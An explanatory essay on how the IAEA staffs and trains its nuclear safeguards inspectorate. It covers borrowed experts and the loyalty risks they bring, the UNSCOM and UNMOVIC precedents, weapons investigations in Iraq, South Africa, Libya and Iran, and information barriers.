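Even a skilled inspector can work in a country only if its government agrees. Comprehensive safeguards agreements let a state object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several of the most experienced inspectors, including enrichment specialists. The IAEA could send others, but they didn't know the Iranian plants as well.

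### Cost-free experts

To get a cost-free expert, the safeguards department sends the support programmes a task proposal, as it does for a new instrument. SSTS, a US government committee, oversees the American programme and sets out its rules in *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017). Brookhaven National Laboratory looks for at least three candidates in national laboratories, companies and government agencies. Candidates normally have to be American citizens under 65. The first appointment lasts two years, and the committee can extend it to a total of five.

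A government can give the IAEA the money for an expert's salary, pay the expert directly, or share the cost with the agency. The United States usually gives the money to the IAEA, which makes the expert somewhat more independent of the donor. The conflict of loyalty is more obvious when an expert's home laboratory still pays the salary.

According to SSTS, these experts can take part in inspections but may not act as inspectors, manage staff or sign documents on the IAEA's behalf. The IAEA draws up a work plan for each expert and sends Brookhaven a progress report every quarter. The donor therefore knows roughly what its expert is working on, although the reports are about the task and shouldn't contain confidential safeguards information.

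Most American cost-free experts work in the divisions that support inspectors, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *International Atomic Energy Agency Cost Free Expert (CFE) Opportunities*. UKNNL reports that Britain provided three experts between 2021 and 2024 to work on evaluating data. In the IAEA's 2022–2023 work plan, experts from the United States and Japan helped with training. The plan also included a Japanese-funded expert who would help the department bring in cost-free experts and junior officers faster.

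Outsiders can't easily find out how many cost-free experts there are or where they come from. The IAEA's staffing report covers only people on the regular budget, and its report on women in the secretariat also leaves out cost-free experts and junior professional officers. Member states can look up general information about both groups on a restricted portal. A public count of cost-free experts by nationality and division would show whether a few donors supply most of the experts in a sensitive area, and would cost the IAEA almost nothing.

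### Recruits from outside the rich nuclear states

Sixteen states have agreements to fund junior professional officers. Most of these states are rich, and the others include China and Russia. Together they paid for 57 officers across the whole agency in the two years to June 2025.

Georgia Tech's *Associate NDA Systems Engineer JPO at the IAEA* (2023) advertised a typical American post to its graduates, for an engineer to work on instruments that measure nuclear material without destroying it. Candidates had to be American citizens under 33 with a degree and two years' experience, which could include graduate research. Pay started at about $74,000 a year tax-free, and the officer's move back to the United States at the end was also paid for. An equally good engineer from Ghana could not apply, and would miss two years of IAEA experience that helps in later competitions for regular posts.

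The safeguards traineeship is meant for people like that engineer. Since 1983 the IAEA has trained 191 people from 75 states, or between four and five a year. Of the eight trainees in 2024, four came from Africa (Togo, Rwanda, Namibia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo), two from the Middle East (Kuwait and Jordan) and two from South-East Asia (Thailand and the Philippines). Six countries and the European Commission supported their training.

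The IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* offers up to nine places for about eight months, in Vienna and at nuclear sites in member states. Governments nominate candidates, and the IAEA prefers those from countries with few staff in the secretariat or with a small, growing or non-existent nuclear industry. Trainees study subjects such as reactor physics, radiochemistry and the fuel cycle, and get about €17,000 in stipends in total. They must confirm in writing that the IAEA has not promised them a job. Many will be more useful at home, since inspectors rely on national officials to keep accurate accounts of nuclear material.

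TechTrack, which the safeguards department launched in 2024, tackles the shortage of junior posts more directly. The IAEA is asking donors to fund up to 20 positions in the two lowest professional grades, equal to about a quarter of the agency's regular staff now in those grades. People of more than 100 nationalities have applied. If donors let the IAEA choose freely among them, applicants will be able to get a junior post without their own government paying for it. But the scheme still depends on donors, and a government may prefer to spend the money on its own graduates.

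The IAEA's consultants come from a wide range of countries. In June 2025 it had 280 on the regular budget, 44% of them from developing countries. India had the most, with 23, followed by Austria with 20 and Britain with 16. The United States had 12. Each consultant has a defined task with an end date, and consultants are not staff. Their contracts include rules on conflicts of interest, which matter if, for example, a consultant advises on a detector's specification and then joins a company that wants to build it.

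Among regular professional staff, the share from developing countries rose from 32% to 35% in two years. Citizens of the five nuclear-weapon states make up 311 of the regular professionals (27%) and four of the six deputy directors general. Americans are the largest group, with 98, but the IAEA counts North America as 31 people short of what its share of the regular budget would justify. The fairest distribution depends on whether staffing should reflect budget contributions, population or the number of member states.

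### How an inspector learns the job

The IAEA hires inspectors in groups, with one vacancy notice covering posts in all three regional divisions and the office for verification in Iran. New recruits then take the six-month, ten-module Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards. Eleven inspectors finished it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025.

Recruits may have spent ten years running a reactor or a radiation laboratory, but few have inspected someone else's plant. They have to learn what the safeguards agreements allow, how to compare a plant's accounts with the material in it, and how to use the IAEA's detectors and seals. The IAEA has its own laboratories for some of this training.

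The recruits then practise whole inspections at working plants. Three of these exercises took place in the year to June 2025. In an earlier one at Dukovany, a nuclear power plant in the Czech Republic, new inspectors practised checking fresh fuel and discussed their next steps with officials from the Czech nuclear authority. An inspector who finds that a fuel assembly's number doesn't match the records has to work out whether the mismatch is a clerical error, ask the operator the right questions, and write a report that colleagues in Vienna can use. Other courses at plants teach staff to check that a building matches the design the state declared, and to conduct the short-notice visits that the additional protocol allows.

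Eleven new inspectors a year would not be enough to maintain the present number, about 275 in the field. Inspectors would have to stay for 25 years on average. If they left after seven, the IAEA would need about 39 recruits a year. Intakes vary, and some inspectors stay much longer than the rotation policy suggests, but a few more years of small intakes would probably leave the IAEA short of inspectors.

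Training continues after the introductory course. In the year to June 2025, the safeguards department ran 47 different courses a total of 78 times, including 34 times outside Vienna. Some courses cover subjects other than nuclear physics. Canada has provided a course on how to avoid injury in falls, and Britain has expanded its courses in leadership and in negotiation, which helps inspectors when an operator is reluctant to open a locked room.

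### Why the IAEA needs other people's plants

Most of the courses outside Vienna take place at member states' nuclear facilities, which classrooms or simulators could not easily replace. In a training laboratory, an inspector can get a clean reading from a small uranium sample. In a real store, radiation from hundreds of other containers interferes with the measurement, labels are hard to read, and the operator wants the inspectors to finish before the next shift. Inspectors also need to practise at spent-fuel ponds. Building a pond, a reactor or an enrichment plant just for training would cost far more than the IAEA could afford.

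The host also supplies people. Its engineers explain the plant and play the part of the operator, its radiation staff keep the visitors safe, and its officials may lend real accounting records. In early 2022, the IAEA needed access to plants for more than 25 courses and called this access "indispensable". It wanted guaranteed access for ten high-priority courses a year over the next five years, because the pandemic had closed many sites to visitors. Support programmes also provided a cost-free expert and a junior professional officer to work on staff training.

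By mid-2025 the IAEA had over 60 training tasks under way with support programmes, but its list of needs in January 2026 still included training on spent-fuel measurement inside plants and on gas centrifuge plants. Training at centrifuge plants is especially hard to arrange because only a few countries have them and their operators limit what visitors may see to protect the design. So the countries with the most sensitive technology partly decide how well new inspectors will understand it.

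Relying on governments for training sites seems less dangerous than relying on them for laboratory results. A host would find it hard to teach inspectors something false about a reactor without other instructors noticing. It is more likely that inspectors will get used to the plants that friendly governments offer. Someone who has trained mostly in well-kept European power stations may be slower to notice something odd in an old research centre elsewhere. The IAEA can reduce this risk by using many hosts and sending new inspectors out with experienced colleagues.

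### Are borrowed experts worth having?

The best argument for cost-free experts is that they bring skills the IAEA doesn't yet have. The agency had no experienced satellite imagery team before it opened a unit for this work in 2001. Britain initially provided an analyst experienced in studying images of nuclear sites, and later helped pay for images and equipment. Satellite analysis has since become a routine part of the IAEA's work, and ideally cost-free experts help the agency make new skills routine in this way.

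The American rules are meant to produce this result. SSTS prefers to fund experts for new projects or one-off needs, and considers the IAEA responsible for staffing its essential long-term work. But when budgets are tight, the IAEA also needs donors for ordinary jobs. Training inspectors is essential, long-term work, yet in 2022 it depended on donors for access to plants and for some of the staff. SSTS lists helping the IAEA "cope with budget constraints" among the reasons for providing experts.

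Speed is a weaker argument for borrowing staff. SSTS warns that recruitment can be lengthy because the American programme and the IAEA each have their own procedures. The IAEA also described the time and resources needed to bring in experts and junior officers as a challenge, which is why it wanted the Japanese-funded expert to help. A borrowed specialist may still arrive sooner than the IAEA could create a permanent post, which requires room in the budget.

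The experts save the regular budget a salary, but IAEA staff have to supervise them and learn from them before they leave. An expert who needs six months to learn the department's systems uses up a quarter of a two-year appointment. The IAEA advertises these placements to governments as a way to develop national skills. This gives donors a good reason to take part, but it also means they expect the expert back.

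Loss of knowledge is probably the most common harm. It also happens when regular staff leave, and 30 people in the safeguards department will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027. In 2022 the department made its training section responsible for preserving knowledge but gave it few people for the task. Four years later, the IAEA was still asking donors for help with staff turnover. It could require every cost-free expert to train a named member of the regular staff, though this works only if there is a regular staff member available to train.

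### Rules on loyalty and secrecy

Divided loyalty is less common but potentially much more serious. *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) explains that the IAEA does not show a state its detailed plan for inspecting that state. A disloyal employee could tell a government where inspectors intended to look, or pass on another country's industrial secrets, such as the layout of an enrichment plant.

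Under the Statute, staff must not take instructions from outside the IAEA or disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. Brookhaven National Laboratory tells American applicants that IAEA staff are international civil servants. It also asks candidates for junior posts not to mention a security clearance in their applications (Brookhaven's page on these posts). Omitting it may make the applications look more neutral, but many good candidates have still worked in secret programmes.

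The IAEA also tries to limit the damage one person could do. In 1997, when the additional protocol was about to bring in much more information from states, the Board approved a confidentiality regime that requires the IAEA to classify information and give people access only to what they need for their work. The safeguards department keeps its most sensitive files on a network with no connection to the internet. Staff receive security training, and the department regularly tests its defences.

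Restricting access works better than a promise of loyalty because it protects against both careless and dishonest staff. But it is hard to restrict access for some of the most useful experts. Someone who improves the software for analysing inspection data may need to see the data, and someone who maintains a computer network may be able to see almost everything on it. The ban on cost-free experts acting as inspectors or managers doesn't solve this problem, because a technician can have more access than a manager.

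Cost-free experts also have to think about their next job. An engineer who will return to an American or Russian laboratory in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Regular staff who must leave after seven years face the same pressure later. Permanent contracts would reduce this pressure, but the IAEA would then have fewer staff with recent industry experience.

### Seconded inspectors in Iraq

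The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) is the best-known case of borrowed staff damaging an inspectorate. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed weapons specialists within weeks and had no secure budget, so governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. The inspectors worked for the UN, but their careers still depended on their own ministries and armed forces.

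UNSCOM's staff were good at the job. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. Its biologists also found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

Because Iraq kept hiding documents and equipment, UNSCOM started using intelligence methods. Its inspectors listened in on the Iraqi security forces who were moving material to keep it from them, and national intelligence services helped them interpret what they heard. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had been an intelligence officer in the US Marines, resigned in August 1998. The next month The Washington Post reported that Israeli intelligence had helped UNSCOM.

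In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence for itself. In March The Washington Post added that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without UNSCOM's knowledge and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications. American officials maintained that the eavesdropping had supported the inspections.

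For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them. The disclosures made the accusation look at least partly true. UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the disclosures did not end the inspections. But they made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters to argue that it should go back.

### UN employees in UNMOVIC

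In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue, so governments no longer paid their own nationals. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became its chairman in 2000. He recruited from more countries and insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none in return.

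These changes removed the most obvious reason to doubt the inspectors' loyalty. Saddam Hussein still accused them of spying in January 2003, but no disclosures like those of 1999 followed. A UN contract alone could not guarantee loyalty, since an employee can still secretly work for a government. It also would not have stopped anyone from hiding listening equipment in a camera system. Preventing that requires the kind of checks the IAEA makes on donated equipment.

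UNMOVIC lost some experience as a result. Specialists in biological weapons and missiles mostly worked for governments, and many could not or would not give up those jobs for a short UN contract. Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that the new staff knew too little about weapons. UNMOVIC responded by hiring several UNSCOM veterans and training a reserve of more than 300 people. Many in the reserve kept their jobs at home until UNMOVIC called them up, so it still depended on their employers to release them.

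UNMOVIC also had plenty of time to prepare, because Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002, nearly three years after the Security Council created the commission. An inspectorate that had to start work within weeks, as UNSCOM did in 1991, could hardly have recruited and trained its staff this way. Iraqi oil revenue paid the salaries, and few other inspectorates could count on such funding.

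UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its chemical or biological weapons programmes. An American-led search after the March 2003 invasion found no stockpiles either. The new inspectors had been right, but this doesn't prove they were as skilled as UNSCOM's. There was little left to find, so nobody knows how they would have done against a large hidden programme.

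The IAEA's arrangements for cost-free experts combine features of UNMOVIC and UNSCOM. The agency pays the salaries of most of the American experts, as UNMOVIC did with its staff, but a government decides whether to fund the post and usually puts forward only its own citizens, as in UNSCOM. To copy UNMOVIC completely, the IAEA would have to move these posts to the regular budget when it is already leaving regular posts vacant. A cheaper improvement would be to refuse experts whom a government pays directly, and to ask donors to fund some posts that are open to candidates of any nationality.

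## Investigating weapons work with borrowed weapons experts

Cost-free experts mostly help with work that the IAEA already does. To judge whether a state has worked on the bomb itself, inspectors need people who learned the subject in a secret national programme, and in 1993 the IAEA had only one such person on its payroll. The agency also has to show that it has the authority to ask about weaponisation at all, and it must withhold much of what its weapons experts learn from the rest of its staff.

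### The dispute over authority

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, but much weapons work uses none. In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said that the agency's authority to investigate such work was limited "absent some nexus linking the activity to nuclear material". Governments that prefer a narrow mandate for inspectors have relied on this remark ever since. Russia is among the governments that have questioned the agency's authority, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

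Laura Rockwood, formerly a senior IAEA lawyer, considers this a misreading. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) point out in *IAEA Safeguards* that the model agreement requires no such link. Under its paragraph 73(b), the IAEA may request a special inspection, which goes beyond the usual places and information, whenever a state has not given it enough information to do its job. Signs of weapons work are a reason to doubt that the state has declared all its nuclear material, and checking that is plainly the IAEA's business. They add that the word "nexus" began as tactical advice inside the secretariat, because a request for a special inspection must persuade a politically divided Board, which is easier to convince if the evidence involves nuclear material.

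Some lawyers would restrict the IAEA much further. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) argued that in Iran the agency could lawfully check only declared material. It also found a real weakness in the IAEA's case. The agency had told its members that at a 1995 meeting the Board had confirmed its duty to look for undeclared activities, but the minutes show that the chairman read out a summary, several governments objected to it, and no vote was held.

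But the Board usually decides without voting, and other evidence supports the wider reading. The model agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. During the negotiations, the other governments rejected South Africa's proposal to limit inspectors to material that the state had reported. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to special inspections. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) also say that the IAEA may look for undeclared material, so the narrow reading has little support outside a few governments and scholars.

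The IAEA has formally demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site only once, in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused, then refused again after the Board declared access "essential and urgent", and the matter went to the UN Security Council. The American weapons engineer Robert Kelley argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the IAEA has in practice forfeited the right to special inspections by not using it. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which a state can present as voluntary.

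Even if inspectors find weapons research, it may not break any rule. Hibbs (2015) explains in *How to Stop States From 'Weaponizing' Nuclear Programs* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't expressly forbid the mathematics, science and engineering needed to turn material into a bomb. The Soviet Union proposed banning "preparation for manufacture" during the treaty negotiations, but the other parties did not accept it. Hibbs adds that several treaty members in good standing have done some of this research.

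One proposal is to let the Security Council police weaponisation, since its five permanent members are the nuclear-weapon states and have the experts. Hibbs doubts that most other states would accept this, because they already resent how much those five decide. The Belfer Center paper describes the legal argument as a distraction. It says the IAEA clearly has the authority to investigate, but will seldom have a lead to follow because weapons work is so hard to detect.

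### Keeping bomb designs from the inspectors

Once inspectors have a lead, they may come across information that most of them are not allowed to have. *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Chalmers, 2015) calls information "proliferative" if passing it from a nuclear-weapon state to a non-nuclear-weapon state would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and "sensitive" if passing it on would break a country's own secrecy rules. A British official who showed an American warhead drawing to a French colleague might break only national rules, but showing it to a Brazilian colleague would also violate the treaty.

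Many IAEA inspectors come from states without nuclear weapons, and Kelley notes that the agency does not formally vet its staff or give them security clearances. The usual solution is to let only cleared citizens of nuclear-weapon states read the most dangerous papers. These readers then tell their colleagues what to look for without explaining exactly why.

This keeps the designs from spreading, but it also prevents most of the secretariat and the Board from checking the experts' reasoning. They can check the experts' predictions, for example whether a workshop contains the equipment that a drawing implies. They can also ask a second expert from a rival weapon state. For everything else, they have to trust a few people trained by governments with strong interests in the answer.

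The IAEA has investigated weapons work in depth in four countries:

| | Who supplied the weapons expertise | Who saw the sensitive material | What the IAEA concluded | Who disputed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from 1991 | Consultants from member states | The inspection teams and some of the governments behind them | Iraq had run a secret weapons programme; by early 2003 there was no sign that it had restarted | Iraq, until 1995; American officials in 2003 |
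| South Africa, from 1993 | One American engineer on the IAEA's staff | That engineer; reports stayed in Vienna | South Africa's account was true as far as anyone could tell | No major dispute |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Two cleared inspectors from two nuclear-weapon states | Those two inspectors | Libya had bomb drawings but no plant dedicated to using them | No major dispute |
| Iran, to 2015 | A few specialists on the IAEA's staff, and governments that supplied documents | A small group in Vienna; Iran saw only part | Coordinated weapons work until the end of 2003, which did not get beyond studies | Iran and some outside experts |

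### Iraq

The IAEA knew very little about Iraq's programme when the 1991 Gulf War ended. A former inspector recalled in a 1992 IAEA article that the agency's information came from twice-yearly inspections at one research centre, Tuwaitha. The United States knew much more. On the third night of the air campaign, it bombed a fertiliser factory at Al Qaim that was also producing uranium concentrate, which the IAEA had never heard about.

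The Security Council required Iraq to let the inspectors go anywhere and speak to anyone, and gave it no say over their nationality or equipment. The IAEA set up an Action Team outside its normal structure, which reported only to the Director General and the Security Council. About 35 people flew to Iraq on the first mission, according to an inspector's recollections in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes that the IAEA had only a small fraction of the weapon design expertise it needed and relied heavily on consultants from member states. The IAEA also had to borrow gas centrifuge specialists.

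The borrowed experts were good at finding evidence, but the IAEA had trouble controlling them. In September 1991 a team led by an American, David Kay, found papers in Baghdad about Iraq's weapons programme. Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers. Kay also reported directly to Washington, and Iraq accused the team of working for American intelligence. The team's link to the American government was useful, but it gave Iraq an excuse to obstruct the inspectors, as also happened with UNSCOM's seconded inspectors.

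Iraq denied until 1995 that it had had a nuclear weapons programme, although inspectors had by then exposed and destroyed much of it, as the Arms Control Association recounts. They had less success establishing how close Iraq had come to a bomb. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Action Team lacked documents on this, Iraqi officials contradicted one another, and experts' estimates varied. Inspectors could count the enrichment equipment, but even weapons experts could not judge how well Iraqi scientists understood bomb design without documents and honest witnesses.

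By 2003 the IAEA had a large standing team with 12 years of experience in Iraq. That January, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. In *The Age of Deception*, he recalls strong criticism from Western officials who had convinced themselves that the programme existed. The American-led invasion that March turned up no such programme.

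### South Africa

South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It had broken no agreement with the IAEA and did not have to show inspectors its former weapons sites, but it invited them to visit.

The IAEA was unhappy about losing control of the Action Team, so it staffed these visits almost entirely with its own employees. One of them, Kelley, an American with a security clearance, spent about 30 days in the field investigating the weapons. An American expert briefed the team beforehand on sites the United States knew about. Other inspectors spent hundreds of working days reconciling South Africa's enrichment records with its stock of uranium.

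That accounting was an important check on the weapons investigation, because a hidden bomb would have left a gap in the uranium records. The inspectors needed it, since South Africa had already destroyed most of the weapons and most of the weapons programme's records. They once unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium.

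South Africa did not let inspectors ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions, or examine the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and reports that the inspectors still concluded that, as far as they could determine, everything South Africa had declared about its weapons work was true. The IAEA took until 2010 to draw the broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

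Kelley is a well-placed witness, but he did the weapons part of the investigation himself, and it would now be difficult for anyone else to review it. The IAEA kept the inspection reports in Vienna and did not share them with member states. It lost the files on the day-to-day work in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, someone shredded them. All the inspectors have retired, and many have died. A weapon state can train new specialists in its own laboratories, but the IAEA has only its records and former staff to learn from.

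### Libya

In December 2003 Libya publicly gave up a secret nuclear programme after negotiating with the United States and Britain. It had bought centrifuge equipment from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. American and British intelligence knew a good deal about this, but Kelley writes that a set of drawings and instructions for a bomb surprised everyone.

Western governments wanted the investigation to be thorough but also to look international. By then the IAEA had its own centrifuge specialists, largely because of its years in Iraq, and they handled the enrichment side. Member states agreed that two cleared inspectors from two nuclear-weapon states would read the bomb drawings. Those inspectors then searched Libya for the tools and skills needed to build the device. The IAEA reported in 2004 that it had not identified any facility dedicated to making weapon components. The drawings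 went to the United States under IAEA seal.

Between 1991 and 2004, the IAEA therefore developed its own centrifuge expertise after first relying on borrowed knowledge. It could not do the same with bomb design, because it had to replace each specialist who left with another from a weapon state, and these specialists could not legally train colleagues from anywhere else.

Destroying sensitive papers is the surest way to keep them secret, but it also destroys evidence. Swiss investigators found bomb designs in the files of a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed them under IAEA supervision, and critics complained that prosecutors and investigators might still have needed them. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is to analyse evidence thoroughly before destroying it.

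### Iran and the documents from other governments

In Iraq, South Africa and Libya, inspectors eventually had the government's cooperation or a Security Council mandate to search almost anywhere. In Iran they had neither, and the case for past weapons work rested largely on documents from other states.

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA papers that they said came from an Iranian engineer's laptop. The papers described work on explosives and on a missile warhead. In a 117-page reply in 2008, Iran said they were forged or unrelated to nuclear weapons. The governments that had supplied the evidence did not let the IAEA give Iran many of the documents. The agency therefore could not properly confront Iran with the evidence, and Iran's complaint about this was fair regardless of what it had done.

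In November 2011 the IAEA published its analysis in an annex to its regular report on Iran. The agency had more than a thousand pages of documents, as well as information from more than ten member states, and found the material "overall, credible". According to the annex, Iran had run a structured weapons programme before the end of 2003, and some of the work might have continued.

The IAEA tested the material by comparing what different governments had supplied, looking for agreement on people, organisations and dates. It then compared this with information it had collected itself, including inspection results, purchasing records, satellite images and interviews with members of Khan's network. Specialists also judged whether the technical content made sense. Iran confirmed some details, such as names and addresses, but denied that they had anything to do with nuclear weapons.

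Purchasing records are strong evidence, because a forger would have had to know what Iran had really ordered. Agreement among governments is weaker evidence than it appears, because intelligence services share information and several may have passed on reports from a single source. The IAEA could not fully rule this out, because governments rarely reveal their sources.

Kelley, a former inspector, was among the critics. In a January 2012 article for Bloomberg, he argued that nearly all the evidence concerned the years before 2004 and that the few later items were weak. The IAEA's own conclusions were also firmer for the earlier period. Still, his public disagreement was awkward for the agency because he was one of the few people who had done this work for it. Outsiders could not settle the argument because they had not seen the documents.

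Russia objected more generally to the use of intelligence and to the lack of reliable protection against forgeries. The Belfer Center paper replies that the IAEA's Statute asks members to share helpful information, and that intelligence helped expose every serious safeguards violation up to then. It adds that inspectors can easily test a claim about a particular place by going there. Christopher Ford, a former American official, also defends the agency's legal approach in *IAEA Legal Standards*, pointing out that Iran had secretly imported uranium and experimented with plutonium separation.

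Visiting a suspected site is a useful test only if the state opens it in time. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building at Parchin, a military complex where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives. Iran did not let the agency in until September 2015. By then satellite images had shown extensive construction at the site, and the IAEA judged that this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Iranian staff took the samples while the IAEA monitored them, and critics called this self-inspection.

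### The 2015 assessment and the nuclear archive

In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

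The Board then closed the matter, which suited the governments that had just concluded a nuclear deal with Iran. Hibbs had written that June, before the deal, that Iran's denial of any weapons work was a "deal breaker" for them, but they accepted an agreement without a confession. Critics complained that diplomacy had cut the investigation short. Still, the assessment contradicted Iran on the main point, and it did not support the view that Iran had nearly finished a bomb.

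In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken a large archive of Iranian weapons documents from Tehran. New Paradigms Forum's *Iranian Nuclear Safeguards Concerns and the Integrity of the IAEA Safeguards System*, which presents the American government's view, describes the archive as records of Iran's former weapons programme. It adds that Iran had kept many of the programme's scientists together in one organisation. Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication.

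Israel was not a neutral source, but this time the IAEA could test some of the information independently. It asked for access to places that Iran had never declared, took swipe samples there, and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. This turned a question about weapons documents into one about nuclear material, which the agency's own staff could investigate without weapons experts.

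This also gave the IAEA a stronger legal position, because its Board could find Iran in non-compliance without deciding whether designing a bomb on paper violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recounts that the Board based its finding of 12 June 2025 on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations.

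### Verifying a warhead without learning its design

Weapons experts would be less important if inspectors could check a secret object without learning its secrets. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The two countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium left over from dismantled weapons, and wanted to show that they would not use it in weapons again. Some of it was still in the shape of weapon parts. If inspectors had measured those parts in the normal way, they could have learned about the design, for example by matching the mass of the material to a particular type of warhead.

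The solution was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. A typical check would go like this:

1. The host state and the inspectors agree on the questions. They might ask whether a container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum.
2. The host's staff put the closed container in a measuring chamber.
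3. Detectors measure its radiation and send the data to a computer in a shielded cabinet, which the inspectors cannot open.
4. The computer compares the data with the agreed limits and turns on a green or red light for each question.
5. The computer erases the data. If anyone opens the cabinet during the measurement, the power goes off.
6. The inspectors seal the container, so that they can recognise it later without measuring it again.

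The limits have to be fixed in advance, because even yes-or-no answers can give away a secret. If inspectors could choose a new minimum mass each time, they could halve the range of possible masses with every measurement. After ten measurements, they would know the mass to within about a thousandth of the original range.

The harder problem is getting both sides to trust the same device. The host has to be sure that it doesn't store or transmit secret data, and the inspectors have to be sure that it doesn't show a green light regardless of what is in the container. The host may suspect a hidden memory if the inspectors supply the device, while the inspectors may suspect a hidden switch if the host does. Each side would like to be the last to examine it before use, but only one can be. After the device has measured a secret object, the host will probably not let the inspectors take the device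 away to examine it, since some data might remain inside.

The two sides can reduce these doubts by designing the device together and keeping the electronics simple. They can build several identical units and choose at random which to use and which to take apart, as the IAEA can do with donated cameras. Inspectors can also test the device with plutonium that is not secret, and with an empty container. However, a hidden switch might be off during tests, and random selection would not remove a flaw in a chip that all the units share.

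In 2002 the three parties declared the initiative a success and ended it without putting the system into use. Kelley writes that Russia and the United States might have accepted the remaining loopholes between themselves, but judged the risk too great with inspectors from states without nuclear weapons. The barrier matters most for these inspectors because most of the IAEA's staff come from such states.

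Britain and Norway later studied the same problem together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a state dismantling a nuclear weapon, and Britain played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. They used a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead. Reversing the roles let each side experience the other's worries, and because the secrets were invented, there was no risk of revealing a real design. The project also produced a prototype information barrier, showing that a state without nuclear weapons can help develop this equipment.

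An information barrier could help the IAEA verify disarmament, but it would not have helped much in Iraq or Iran. It works only for objects the host presents and questions both sides have agreed on. Investigators of a hidden programme have to read documents, question scientists and follow unexpected leads, and a pass-or-fail result cannot replace expert judgement in that work. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, makes a similar point about a possible agreement with North Korea, under which the IAEA's role could be "as wide or as limited as the parties agree".

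### Losing access in Iran

Until June 2025 the IAEA knew Iran's declared uranium stock very well. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it, and the IAEA estimated the rest from how the plants had been running.

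Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

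By June 2026 the IAEA had to report that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. It still had its specialists, but it had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material is and who has handled it.

Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying or whether they had anything to do with the uranium, so it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks.

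The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the tunnels.

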